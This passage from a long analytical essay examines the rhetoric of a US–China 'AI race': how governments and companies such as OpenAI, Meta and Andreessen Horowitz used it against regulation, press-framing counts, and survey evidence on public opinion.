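In the next sentence, the drafters predicted that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem" would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The prediction closely resembles Putin's sentence, although nothing shows that they had it in mind, and they promised more modest rewards than he had. They compared the contest to the space race, as John R. Allen and Amir Husain had in 2017.

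The Trump administration used the race to argue for lighter regulation, quicker permits for data centres and power lines, and exports of American AI to friendly countries. It also asked for stricter enforcement of export controls on chips. Yet in August 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a weakened AI chip to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December he said the company could sell the much better H200 there for 25 percent.

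Banning American chip sales to China and allowing them can both be defended as ways to win the race. Supporters of the sales, including Nvidia, said that Chinese developers who depend on American chips would strengthen American technology and weaken Huawei. Opponents said that the sales gave China what it lacked most, computing power. If the goal of winning justifies both policies, officials have to choose between them on other grounds.

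### Talking to the other side

The same governments also held talks. In November 2023, China joined the United States, Britain, the European Union and more than 20 other countries in signing a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first government talks on AI, which ended without a joint statement. That November, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was easy to make because neither side had announced any wish to do otherwise, but an all-out race would seem to rule out such limits.

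The United Nations has moved more slowly on autonomous weapons. Government experts met in November 2017, two months after Putin had forecast wars between drones, but reached no official conclusions, according to a 2018 Congressional Research Service report. Russia announced that it wouldn't respect a ban. Some analysts worried that holding the discussion in an arms-control forum pushed everyone towards two extremes, "arms races" and "bans". Governments didn't agree to start developing international rules until 21 November 2026, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). The experts have two years to write the rules, and governments haven't decided whether they will be binding. Russia has resisted binding rules, and the United States proposed a non-binding agreement.

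### Britain and the European Union

Governments that couldn't expect to win the race between America and China looked for a different role because of it. In April 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Britain's parliament, concluded that Britain was unlikely to match American and Chinese investment in AI. It recommended that Britain use its universities, law and institutions to lead in the ethics of AI.

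Nine days later, on 25 April, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*. It cited American research spending and China's plan, which it described as "targeting global leadership by 2030". The Commission concluded from the comparison that Europe should invest more, with a target of over €20 billion a year in combined public and private funding, and offer AI that people could trust, with ethical guidelines and clear rules on liability. The CRS briefing, published the next day, presented the same Chinese plan as a warning about military rivals.

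The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and puts strict conditions on others, such as hiring and policing. But in February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, said in Paris that the AI race was far from over and announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. That November, the Commission proposed delaying some of the Act's main requirements, after companies and several governments complained that the rules were holding Europe back.

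The British government followed in 2021 with a ten-year plan to make the country a "global AI superpower". It acted as a mediator at the Bletchley Park summit, where inviting China was controversial among British politicians and allies. In Paris in February 2025, some 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States refused.

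## How companies used the national race

In March 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each sent the White House advice on its coming AI strategy. The three compete with one another for customers and staff, but their letters described competition with foreign countries. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google described a "global AI competition", and Anthropic pointed to China's efforts to build powerful systems with military uses. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a legal study of how companies and politicians use the race to argue against regulation, quotes all three. OpenAI's date matches the one in China's plan, although the State Council named no country it meant to overtake.

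Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an early critic of arms-race talk, thinks the real race to AGI is "between predominantly US-headquartered companies", a view quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). But in Washington, these companies can present themselves as competing on behalf of the United States, which makes a favour to one of them look like a service to the country.

### The argument and its weak points

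The companies' versions differ in detail, but most of them combine four claims:

1. A rival state, usually China, is close behind the United States in AI.
2. Our company is a large part of America's lead.
3. The proposed rule or break-up would slow our company down.
4. China would gain from the delay, and its gain would matter more than whatever the rule protects.

The claim that China is close behind is awkward for the companies, because a lead that a rival can close quickly has little value. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. A small gap on a test can hide a larger one on harder work, but *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives a more concrete example of a short lead. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept quiet about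 the method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind four months later. If a lead lasts only four months, delaying a release by a few weeks for a safety test gives up little. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and chipmaking machines have lasted for decades. AI that speeds up its own development could also turn a short lead into a long one, though they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to hinder this.

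A company can also lose its lead without its country losing its own. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, another American company, used it to overtake Google. This example is a good answer to a company that says breaking it up would hurt the country's lead. It is a weaker answer to the same objection against a rule that binds every American developer at once.

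Some rules slow companies down more than others. Abiri argues that clear rules often help companies, because uncertainty about liability can paralyse them. But much of the research behind this argument concerns environmental regulation, and findings about products such as car engines may not apply to language models.

China gains from an American rule only if its own companies face lighter ones. According to the AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023), the Chinese government had been tightening competition enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent and adding data protection laws. Even where China's rules are lighter, someone still has to compare the harm from delay with the harm the rule would prevent, and a lobbyist who only mentions China has not done that. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that extra speed is always worth more to national security than oversight,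 though few companies state it so bluntly.

### Altman and the "AGI Manhattan Project"

In the summer of 2017, when the State Council released its plan, Sam Altman sought billions of dollars in government money for OpenAI. He told American intelligence officials that the company needed it to keep up with an "AGI Manhattan Project" already under way in China. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in the New Yorker in April 2026, in an article that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. When the officials asked for evidence, Altman replied, "I've heard things." He made the claim at several meetings and promised one official to follow up with evidence, but never did.

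Intelligence officials looked into Altman's claim about a Chinese project and found no sign of one, according to *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026). One official concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Altman says he doesn't recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly that way. The State Council's plan would have been poor evidence for the claim, because it has no total budget and leaves much of the work to mayors and private companies. Neither account mentions the US government paying OpenAI anything as a result. OpenAI got its billions from investors, including, by Transformer's figures, $13 billion from Microsoft.

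The New Yorker also described an idea OpenAI staff knew as the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, said Greg Brockman wanted to set up "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". Each government would pay because it feared what would happen if only the others did. Executives discussed the approach with at least one possible donor and dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he wasn't serious. In 2016 he had told senators that countries should cooperate on basic research. If the New Yorker's account is right, his company later considered starting a race between states to raise money.

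### Facebook and the threat of a break-up

On 10 April 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had worked for the Trump campaign and secretly collected data on 87 million Facebook users. When one senator asked which changes in the law might prevent a repeat, Zuckerberg said companies should obtain special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition. But he added that they still needed room to innovate, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Quartz's *Zuckerberg’s talking points* gives his full answer. The AI Now Institute later summarised it as a warning that consent requirements would put America behind, although Zuckerberg had accepted such requirements in the same sentence.

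Mark Zuckerberg's notes were blunter. A press photographer captured a line he had prepared in case anyone proposed breaking up Facebook: "US tech companies key asset for America, break up strengthens Chinese companies." Quartz found the argument surprising because Zuckerberg had spent years courting the Chinese government. He had jogged through Beijing's smog and lectured in Mandarin while China continued to block Facebook.

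Others in the industry developed the argument. Sheryl Sandberg, Zuckerberg's deputy, said in 2019 that nobody was going to break up the Chinese companies. In 2021 a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that four bills meant to increase competition would endanger national security. Twelve former defence and intelligence officials followed with a similar letter, and Politico found that all of them had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. A vice-president of the US Chamber of Commerce cited the "global race with China" in opposing a federal privacy bill.

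Congress passed none of these bills. The industry had many other arguments and a lot of money, so it is hard to say how much the argument about China contributed. That argument didn't stop the government from suing Facebook in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Axios' *Meta wins landmark antitrust case over Instagram, WhatsApp acquisitions* (2025) reported that the company, by then called Meta, won in November 2025 and kept both apps. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains that the judge found ample evidence of competition from YouTube and from TikTok, an app that the Chinese company ByteDance created, so Chinese competition for American viewers helped Meta avoid a break-up.

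### Selling AI to the Pentagon

Defence contractors used the race to argue for more government spending on AI, saying that buying too little would help China. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, which supplies AI to armed forces, has said that either America will own AI or China and Russia will. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI systems, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement with the message "America Must Win the AI War" and a link to a five-point plan.

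According to Transformer, the Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts under which the Pentagon may spend up to $10 billion. Wang's July 2023 testimony can't explain Scale AI's deal, which came the year before. The Pentagon was also already keen to work with technology companies. Mark Esper, Trump's defence secretary, cited China in 2019 when he asked them to work with the armed forces, and Robert Work had made much the same case in 2015.

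### The campaign against SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm with large investments in AI, paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and asked Californians to contact their representatives. Marc Andreessen, a founder of the firm, had already written in an essay that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance with it.

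Most of the legislators the warning about China was aimed at voted for the bill anyway, and it passed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, as the campaign had wanted, but his main stated objection was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was. The warning may still have helped make the veto easier. A year later, Newsom signed a lighter law that requires large developers to publish their safety practices.

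### OpenAI's list of requests

OpenAI's March 2025 submission applied the argument more widely than any earlier case. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China, with at least one in every proposal. OpenAI wanted faster construction of data centres, more use of AI by government and fewer copyright limits on training material. It thereby presented a dispute between novelists and a software company over payment as a question of whether democracy would prevail over the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI also wanted relief from state laws, which it said could weaken the economy and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government.

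Google asked for a federal law that would override state rules on the most advanced models. Anthropic asked the government to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers" to the use of AI, but it also used the race to argue for more oversight, asking that federal agencies be able to assess any powerful system quickly.

Much of what the companies asked for appeared in the Trump administration's strategy that July, including quicker permits for data centres, more government purchases of AI and pressure on US states not to regulate. The strategy left out copyright. Trump had ordered a strategy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" in January, before any of the companies replied, so the overlap does not show that they wrote the policy. Google quoted Trump's phrase in its submission and welcomed it. At least some of the race language in these letters came from the government, and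 the companies repeated it alongside their requests.

### Advertisements and election money

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Arbel and Tokson quote the leader of an industry group, who called the ban "important in the race against China", and advertisements with the line "we can't let China get the upper hand". The American Edge Project, an advocacy group with money from Meta, ran its own Facebook and television advertisements about the race. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance "to surge ahead".

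The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. The vote was a large exception to what Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer was an open secret in Washington, that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Many of the 99 senators accepted that America was in a race with China, but they evidently did not think their own states' laws on deepfakes or children's safety would make America lose it.

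The industry then turned to elections. In August 2025, Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, or committee that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. It raised over $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs of its own for state politics.

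Kelly had meanwhile begun using the China argument against politicians. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI rules, Kelly said Chinese propaganda was trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, and that politicians like Sanders were "walking right into it".

### What researchers have found

*When the Chips are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Hashim and Snell, 2026), the paper behind Liu's article in Transformer, follows the race story from 2017 onwards and compares what its promoters said with the policies they wanted and the interests they held. It found that two networks had used the story for nearly opposite ends. Under Joe Biden, a group that included CSET, RAND, Eric Schmidt's organisation and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AGI soon and wanted to keep advanced chips from China.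 Under Trump, a circle around Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel wanted light regulation and wide exports. Some of the promoters made money directly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay in 2024 that called for a trillion-dollar construction programme to beat China. He then started a fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

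A history of this kind can show who stood to gain from the argument, but not that hearing it changed an official's decision. Liu also discloses that Transformer's main funder is the foundation that paid for CSET and RAND's work, so the critics are connected to one of the networks they describe.

The AI Now Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of large technology companies, compiled a timeline of statements, bills and new organisations. It concluded that the race had grown from "a sporadic talking point" into something with institutions behind it. For instance, Schmidt's national commission on AI closed in October 2021, and its private successor opened the same month under the same leaders. The Institute also examined the government's response to the commission's warning that the concentration of AI in a few large firms threatened American competitiveness. The government planned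 to give researchers shared computing power through partnerships with industry, which probably meant renting it from the same firms.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) comes closest to showing that the argument passed from companies to politicians. It analyses the themes of the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, including what it calls "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies promote the country's values and interests by building the technology. Industry witnesses set out this belief, and several senators then took it up. That order suggests the senators may have got the idea from the witnesses, but Ted Cruz was already talking about American leadership and foreign governments in 2016, so some senators didn't need a witness to give them the idea.

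Abiri goes further than the others and calls the link between AI leadership and national security "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". The Senate's vote on the ten-year ban is hard to reconcile with this claim. Abiri also finds a milder version of the same pattern in Beijing, where officials dropped a general licensing requirement from their 2023 rules on generative AI but kept security assessments and political controls on content. Abiri admits that the evidence about the officials' motives is circumstantial.

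### Belief and interest

Some of the people who make the argument believe it. Transformer accepts that some are "true believers", and in a June 2026 Brookings discussion, *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, a speaker named Edelman said that people on both sides "absolutely see this as a race". Belief and self-interest are difficult to separate, because someone who thinks AI will decide the fate of nations is also more likely than most to start an AI company.

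One rough test of sincerity is whether speakers support policies that cost them money. Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, has said that the most advanced chips, which her company makes, should be under export control. Amodei's support for the controls is weaker evidence of sincerity, because chipmakers lose the sales and Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that would use the chips. Zuckerberg has been inconsistent. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta employee, went much further than that charge and told a Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that the company had colluded with the Chinese Communist Party on censorship, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office (2025). Meta has denied her allegations.

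Still, someone with a stake in a claim can be right. Arbel and Tokson, who reject the whole idea of a race, think an American lead in AI is "worth having". But a speaker's stake does justify asking for evidence from someone else. The intelligence officials did this with Altman's claim in 2017 and found no evidence for it.

### Chips

The companies disagree most openly about selling chips to China. At a conference in September 2025, Amodei said that such sales amounted to "mortgaging our future as a country", since chips might be America's only remaining advantage. Su answered that America also had an opportunity to spread its technology around the world. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, measured success by market share, which favors selling. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports all three views and observes that the race can support "almost any position"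 in a debate about AI. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology. A trade group that represents Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, has also opposed stricter controls.

Krishnan and Amodei can both say that America must win because they have different ideas of what it would win. Amodei has warned of what China could do if it built powerful AI first, while Krishnan has dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. If AGI is near and the first country to build it gains a lead large enough to dominate every rival, then each chip sold to China is dangerous. If AI is more like electricity, the country that supplies everyone else's equipment does well, and banning chip sales to China mostly helps Huawei.

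Speakers at the same conference disagreed about regulation. Cruz said that beating China had to come before AI safety rules, because the winner's values would dominate the technology. Navrina Singh, whose company Credo AI sells tools for governing AI, said that America would lose to China if customers couldn't trust American products.

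## What media counts and surveys show

If China's plan and Putin's remark changed how people described AI, articles from before the summer of 2017 should differ from later ones. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown centre, have twice measured the share of AI articles in the press that used race language. Both times, that share peaked in 2015, two years before either statement. This is weaker evidence against 2017 as the turning point than it seems, mainly because the counts combine rivalry between firms with rivalry between states.

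### Two counts from Georgetown

CSET's *Mainframes* (2020) examines the competition frame in English-language articles that the news agency Reuters, the defence site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs published between 2012 and 2019. It records why each writer used the frame: to explain the state of the world, to argue for a change, or to criticise the frame itself. Explanation was the most common purpose, though the other two became more common over time. Among institutions outside the United States, the French and Russian governments were most often connected with using the frame to argue for a change.

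In *RheFrameDetect*, Ghosh and Loustaunau (2021) built software to find the frame automatically and published human coders' counts for articles supplied by CSET. In the three outlets, coders found the frame in 293 of 4,088 AI articles. Two coders reading the same article independently agreed 97 percent of the time on whether it contained the frame. That agreement is good but less impressive than it sounds, because the frame is so rare that two people who assigned it to articles at random, at the rate it actually appears, would agree about 87 percent of the time.

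*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) used a keyword search to cover far more of the press. Of 7.9 million articles from 325 American sources in the LexisNexis news database, 125,567 mentioned AI. The study counted an article as framing AI as a competition if a term such as "Sputnik", "arms race", "battle" or "rivalry" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI. It also searched for three other frames: killer robots, a world without work, and an economic gold rush. Competition was the most common frame, with 1,702 uses, followed by a world without work, with 688.

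| | *Mainframes* | *Contending Frames* |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2012–2019 | 2012–2020 |
| Sources | Reuters, Defense One, Foreign Affairs | 325 American news, trade and press-release sources |
| Method | Human coders | Keyword search |
| AI articles | 4,088 | 125,567 |
| Uses of the competition frame | 293 (7.2%) | 1,702 (1.4%) |
| Year of highest share | 2015 | 2015 |

### More AI articles, the same share

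In 2020 the keyword search found 728 uses of the race frame, equal to 1.3 percent of that year's AI articles, so there were about 56,000 such articles. That leaves 974 uses in about 69,600 articles over the previous eight years, or 1.4 percent. Americans who followed the news came across the frame much more often in 2020 than in 2014, but largely because they came across AI much more often. Part of the increase may also come from changes in the database, because LexisNexis carried some outlets only in 2020 and Imbrie and colleagues did not adjust for this.

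The competition frame's 2015 peak is harder to explain. The killer-robots and world-without-work frames also peaked that year. Weapons and unemployment have little to do with each other, so the later decline in all three frames most likely came from a change in the mix of articles. Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied 43 percent of the AI articles in the sample. As more companies announced AI products, their releases would have lowered every frame's share, even if newspaper reporters were writing about a race as often as before.

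The figures for individual outlets fit this explanation. The New York Times used the competition frame 105 times in its roughly 3,800 AI articles, a rate of nearly 3 percent, compared with 1.1 percent for PR Newswire. But the brief doesn't break the outlets down by year, so the explanation remains a guess.

Imbrie and colleagues instead suggest that foreign-policy writers began to describe AI in harder terms between 2012 and 2015, and that general audiences then picked up the idea of a competition from them. This would fit the Pentagon's public talk of Chinese and Russian rivals in those years, but the evidence is slight. Of the 293 articles that used the frame in the three original outlets, 249 came from Reuters, which serves general newspapers. Defense One published 43 and Foreign Affairs one. Those 44 articles over eight years are too few to show that a specialist debate hardened and then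 spread.

### What the search missed

Human coders also read a sample of about 10,000 LexisNexis articles and found the frame in 6.5 percent of those that mentioned AI, nearly five times the rate of the keyword search. The two sets of articles differ, which may account for part of the gap, but a check by Imbrie and colleagues suggests that the search also missed many articles. They read 250 articles and found six that used one of the four frames but that the search had missed. Applying that rate to all the articles in which the search found nothing gives about 2,900 missed articles, compared with the 3,207 it caught. An estimate based on six articles is rough, but the search may well have missed nearly half of the articles that used a frame. The true level of race talk is therefore uncertain, and the trend is reliable only if the search missed the same proportion every year.

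The search could easily have missed coverage of the two statements. Putin's sentence about the leader in AI becoming the ruler of the world contains none of the search terms that the brief gives as examples, and neither does a plain report that China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030. An article could have quoted both in September 2017 without being counted, unless a phrase like "arms race" also appeared right next to "AI".

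The search could also count uses that have nothing to do with a race for AI leadership. Press-release services account for 509 of the 1,702 uses. The search would have matched a release about a start-up winning an "AI competition" for young companies, or one promising customers a "strategic advantage" from AI.

### Firms and countries in one number

The frame covers any competitors, companies as well as states, which is the most serious problem for anyone asking about 2017. Ghosh and Loustaunau print some of the examples that guided the coding, including a sentence about a "great power rivalry" over technological supremacy and one saying that the Chinese company iFlyTek often beats Facebook, DeepMind and IBM's Watson in speech-processing contests.

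In articles that used the competition frame, AI companies made up 35.9 percent of the organisations mentioned and other companies 19.7 percent, compared with 16.7 percent for American government bodies and 1.4 percent for foreign governments. Google was the organisation mentioned most. These figures probably understate the role of states, because a list of organisations wouldn't include countries such as China. Donald Trump was the person named most often, which suggests that many of the articles were at least partly about governments.

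A steady total could therefore hide the change that people claim for 2017. Suppose that the race frame's share of AI articles was the same in 2015 and 2018, but that passages about countries rose from 30 to 70 of every 100 race passages, while those about firms fell from 70 to 30. The total would not show that the press had gone from describing mainly a contest between companies to describing mainly one between nations. Imbrie and colleagues recognised the problem and suggested that future researchers separate competition between states from competition for talent in the private sector.

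There are hints that such a shift took place. CSET's *Mainframes* opens by quoting three arms-race headlines, from WIRED, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg, that all appeared after China released its plan. The essays it cites against the arms-race idea also appeared after the plan, which suggests that people were using the phrase. One of these, *Beyond the AI Arms Race*, by Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding, warned against zero-sum thinking about America and China in Foreign Affairs in November 2018. But CSET chose these examples to introduce a subject, so they can't replace a count of how often the phrase appeared.

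Counting the phrase "AI arms race" alone would help only a little. Its uses would rise with the number of AI articles, as those of the broader frame did, so they would have to be compared with that number. Business reporters also often use the phrase for companies hiring engineers or buying chips.

### Comparisons between countries

Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *A 'New Arms Race'?*, compared how the Washington Post and the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, covered the contest between China and the United States for leadership in AI. They studied 3,055 texts using a dictionary of search terms and software that recognises names. Their focus on the two countries avoided the problem of mixing states with firms. Both newspapers described AI as a versatile technology with great potential. The Washington Post was more critical, while the Hong Kong paper presented AI as a source of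 economic growth and global influence. The main comparison is between newspapers rather than years, so it is better evidence of how the contest looked from each side than of when reporters began to describe it.

State-aligned media on the Chinese mainland seem to be even more enthusiastic. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2024 analysis that found constant themes of national pride and optimism and almost no mention of risks. National pride also frames AI as a country's achievement, though it doesn't require an opponent.

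A newer study gives reason to doubt that American newspapers are especially preoccupied with competition. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) had two language models state the moral of each of 8,924 English-language news articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles leaned towards morals about risk, greed and bias, and stressed "competitiveness", progress and cooperation less than articles from the other regions did.

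This doesn't show that Americans wrote less about a race. An article that describes a race as dangerous would have a moral about risk, and "competitiveness" may refer to a company's sales. Piper and Pearman also found that much of the difference arose because North American news is more negative in general. About 33 percent of its AI articles were negative, compared with 41 percent of its articles on other subjects.

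The strongest alternative explanation for a change in 2017 is a broader shift in how governments talked about China. *MDAF* (2026) covers five countries' policies towards China from 2010 to 2024. Before 2017, governments more often connected economic interests with engagement, such as access to Chinese markets. Afterwards, they increasingly described trade deficits, technology transfer and supply chains in terms of threat and competition. This shift could have extended to AI even without China's AI plan or Putin's remark. The plan may have contributed a little to the broader shift, but trade deficits had worried American politicians for much longer.

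Abiri gives a later date, arguing that a geopolitical frame has overtaken discussions of AI governance since 2022. That can be true even if reporters were writing about a race between nations in 2017, because legislators had few serious proposals to regulate AI before 2022 and so had little occasion to cite the race as a reason to reject them. The three dates refer to different things, since Transformer's date of 2017 is for American fears of losing to China and CSET's peak in 2015 is for talk of any competition at all.

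### An experiment on arms-race arguments

News articles show what people could have read, but not whether it changed their minds. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested this in a survey of 2,000 American adults in June 2018, nine months after Putin's remark. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning between the United States and China. The researchers then randomly divided them into four groups of about 500. The control group read nothing more, and each of the others read an additional argument.

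The nationalist text called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a leaked memo in which a National Security Council official compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project. The war-risk text described accidents with cyber and nuclear weapons and quoted Elon Musk's reply to Putin about a third world war. The third text gave the same warning about accidents but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking's statement that researchers could "create AI for the good of the world".

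All participants then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages.

| Group | Agreed with more military AI | Agreed with cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 49.4% | 48.5% |
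| Nationalist text | 47.8% | 45.9% |
| War-risk text | 46.1% | 50.3% |
| Common-humanity text | 49.7% | 51.2% |

The texts made little difference, and only the one about the risk of war had a clear effect. Zhang and Dafoe describe that effect as a 27 percent decrease in agreement with more military investment. The figure seems to refer to the average answer on a scale from minus 2, for strong disagreement, to 2, for strong agreement. If people who answered "don't know" count as average, the score falls 27 percent, from about 0.61 to 0.45. The proportion who agreed fell by about three percentage points, which is within the margin of error for groups of this size. Much of the change came from open disagreement, which was 14 percent in the control group and 20 percent among those who had read about the risk of war.

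The nationalist text had no measurable effect on support for military spending, which was slightly lower in that group than in the control group. This is some evidence against the view that warnings about China always persuade people. But the control group had also read that an arms race was beginning, so the researchers could measure only the effect of further arguments on people who had just read about a race between two states, not the effect of reading about the race itself. The nationalist text may have failed because its readers had already absorbed its main point. Testing that would require a group that read about AI with no mention of a race, and ideally another that read about a race between companies.

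Many participants also saw no conflict between the two policies. Answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, where −1 would mean that everyone who favoured one policy opposed the other. Much of the public evidently wanted some effort to win and some cooperation, though the race is usually presented as a choice between the two.

The survey, taken a year after China released its plan, also asked Americans to rate 13 problems that AI might cause. On average, they gave a US–China arms race a 60 percent chance of affecting large numbers of Americans within ten years. They thought surveillance, loss of privacy, fake content and cyberattacks were more likely to do so.

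### What Americans think of the race

The same survey shows that Americans already had a high opinion of Chinese AI in 2018. Zhang and Dafoe asked half of the participants to compare American AI research with that of other industrialised countries, and the other half to do the same for China's. About 46 percent of the first group rated the United States above average or best in the world, and 53 percent of the second group gave China those ratings. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a web version of the survey's chapter on China, contrasts these opinions with figures that favoured the United States. The United States had 42 percent of the world's AI companies and China had 23 percent. American institutions also supplied 34 percent of the presenters at a major AI conference in 2017, compared with 23 percent from Chinese institutions. Zhang and Dafoe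 suggest that media stories about China catching up may have shaped public opinion, although they didn't test this.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults, in which 36 percent thought China was more advanced in developing AI and only 12 percent thought the United States was. Another 18 percent considered them about equal, and a third weren't sure. Pew asked respondents to compare the two countries directly, and Zhang and Dafoe had not, so the two surveys can't show how much opinion changed in between.

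Survey results on how much Americans care about leading in AI depend heavily on the wording. RAND asked 2,000 Americans in the spring of 2025 to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 37 percent gave it a 10 and 72 percent at least a 6. RAND took this as a "resounding yes" on whether Americans see AI as a contest the country must win. That goes too far, because a 6 on such a scale is a mild preference. In Pew's survey, which used words instead of numbers, 43 percent called American leadership extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important and 22 percent not too important or not important at all.

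RAND found that people who were more familiar with AI attached more importance to American leadership but were no more worried than others about China leading. RAND concludes that the worry comes from people's general view of China and has little to do with AI. This fits the evidence that after 2017 governments used harsher language about China on the economy as a whole. People's behaviour was also less hostile than their survey answers. In January 2025 the chat app of the Chinese company DeepSeek became the most downloaded in both major American app stores.

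Opinion is also divided by age and party. Pew Research Center found that 56 percent of people aged 65 and over considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. The figures were 54 percent for Republicans and 34 percent for Democrats. Such large differences suggest that the idea of a national race did not simply spread through the press to everyone. Older Americans may find the comparison with the Cold War more persuasive because they remember it, and since 2025 a Republican president has made winning the race official policy.

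None of these surveys can show whether 2017 was a turning point, because none has an earlier wave with the same questions. At best, they show that the idea was familiar by summer 2018 and that many Americans, though far from all, later cared who leads in AI.

### How to settle the question

One or two people could do the smallest useful study in a few weeks. Ghosh and Loustaunau report that coders marked the competition frame in 1,503 paragraphs from 2012 to 2019. A researcher could record whether the competitors in each paragraph were countries, companies or both. About 35 paragraphs from before July 2017 and 35 from after would usually be enough to detect a rise in the share about countries from one third to two thirds. Detecting a smaller change would take more paragraphs, but plenty are available.

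That would show whether the framing changed. To show that China's plan or Putin's remark changed it, a researcher would also need a fixed list of news outlets that excludes press releases and includes the Washington Post, the Wall Street Journal and The Verge, three outlets that LexisNexis lacked. The count would have to be weekly, because only six weeks separate the plan from the remark and Trump's security strategy followed in December. It should begin well before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, so that a slow rise since then wouldn't look like a jump in 2017.

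The study would also need a comparison with other technologies. Suppose that the share of AI articles describing a contest between countries rose by 20 percentage points in the year after July 2017, and that the same share rose by 15 points for articles on 5G networks and quantum computing. A general change in attitudes to China would then explain most of the increase, leaving at most 5 points for anything specific to AI. In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) proposes 49 standard categories for metaphors in AI policy debates and suggests that language models could apply them to large collections of text. With human coders checking a sample, the same method could separate articles that describe a contest between countries from those that describe one between companies.

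Finally, the researcher could record how many of the articles about a national race mention the plan or the remark. It would be good evidence that the statements changed the framing if articles quoting one of them rose suddenly in the weeks after 20 July or 1 September, with no similar rise in race articles about other technologies. If the rise began in 2016, or if most of the articles mention neither statement, reporters were mainly using the plan and the remark to illustrate a story they were already telling.

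## Whether the race between states was real

Within months of Putin's remark, academics began asking whether governments were actually racing to lead in AI. How often reporters said they were could not settle the question.

### The first critics

Two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), wrote an early critique, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, in November 2017. They still thought the rhetoric of a race reflected "real shifts in strategy", because industry laboratories were competing for a small pool of researchers and countries such as China were announcing ambitious goals for global leadership.

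Their worry was what race talk could do, whether or not it was accurate. They presented the paper at a conference in New Orleans in February 2018, where it shared the prize for best paper. Abel (2018), in *AAAI 2018 Notes*, recorded the risks they described:

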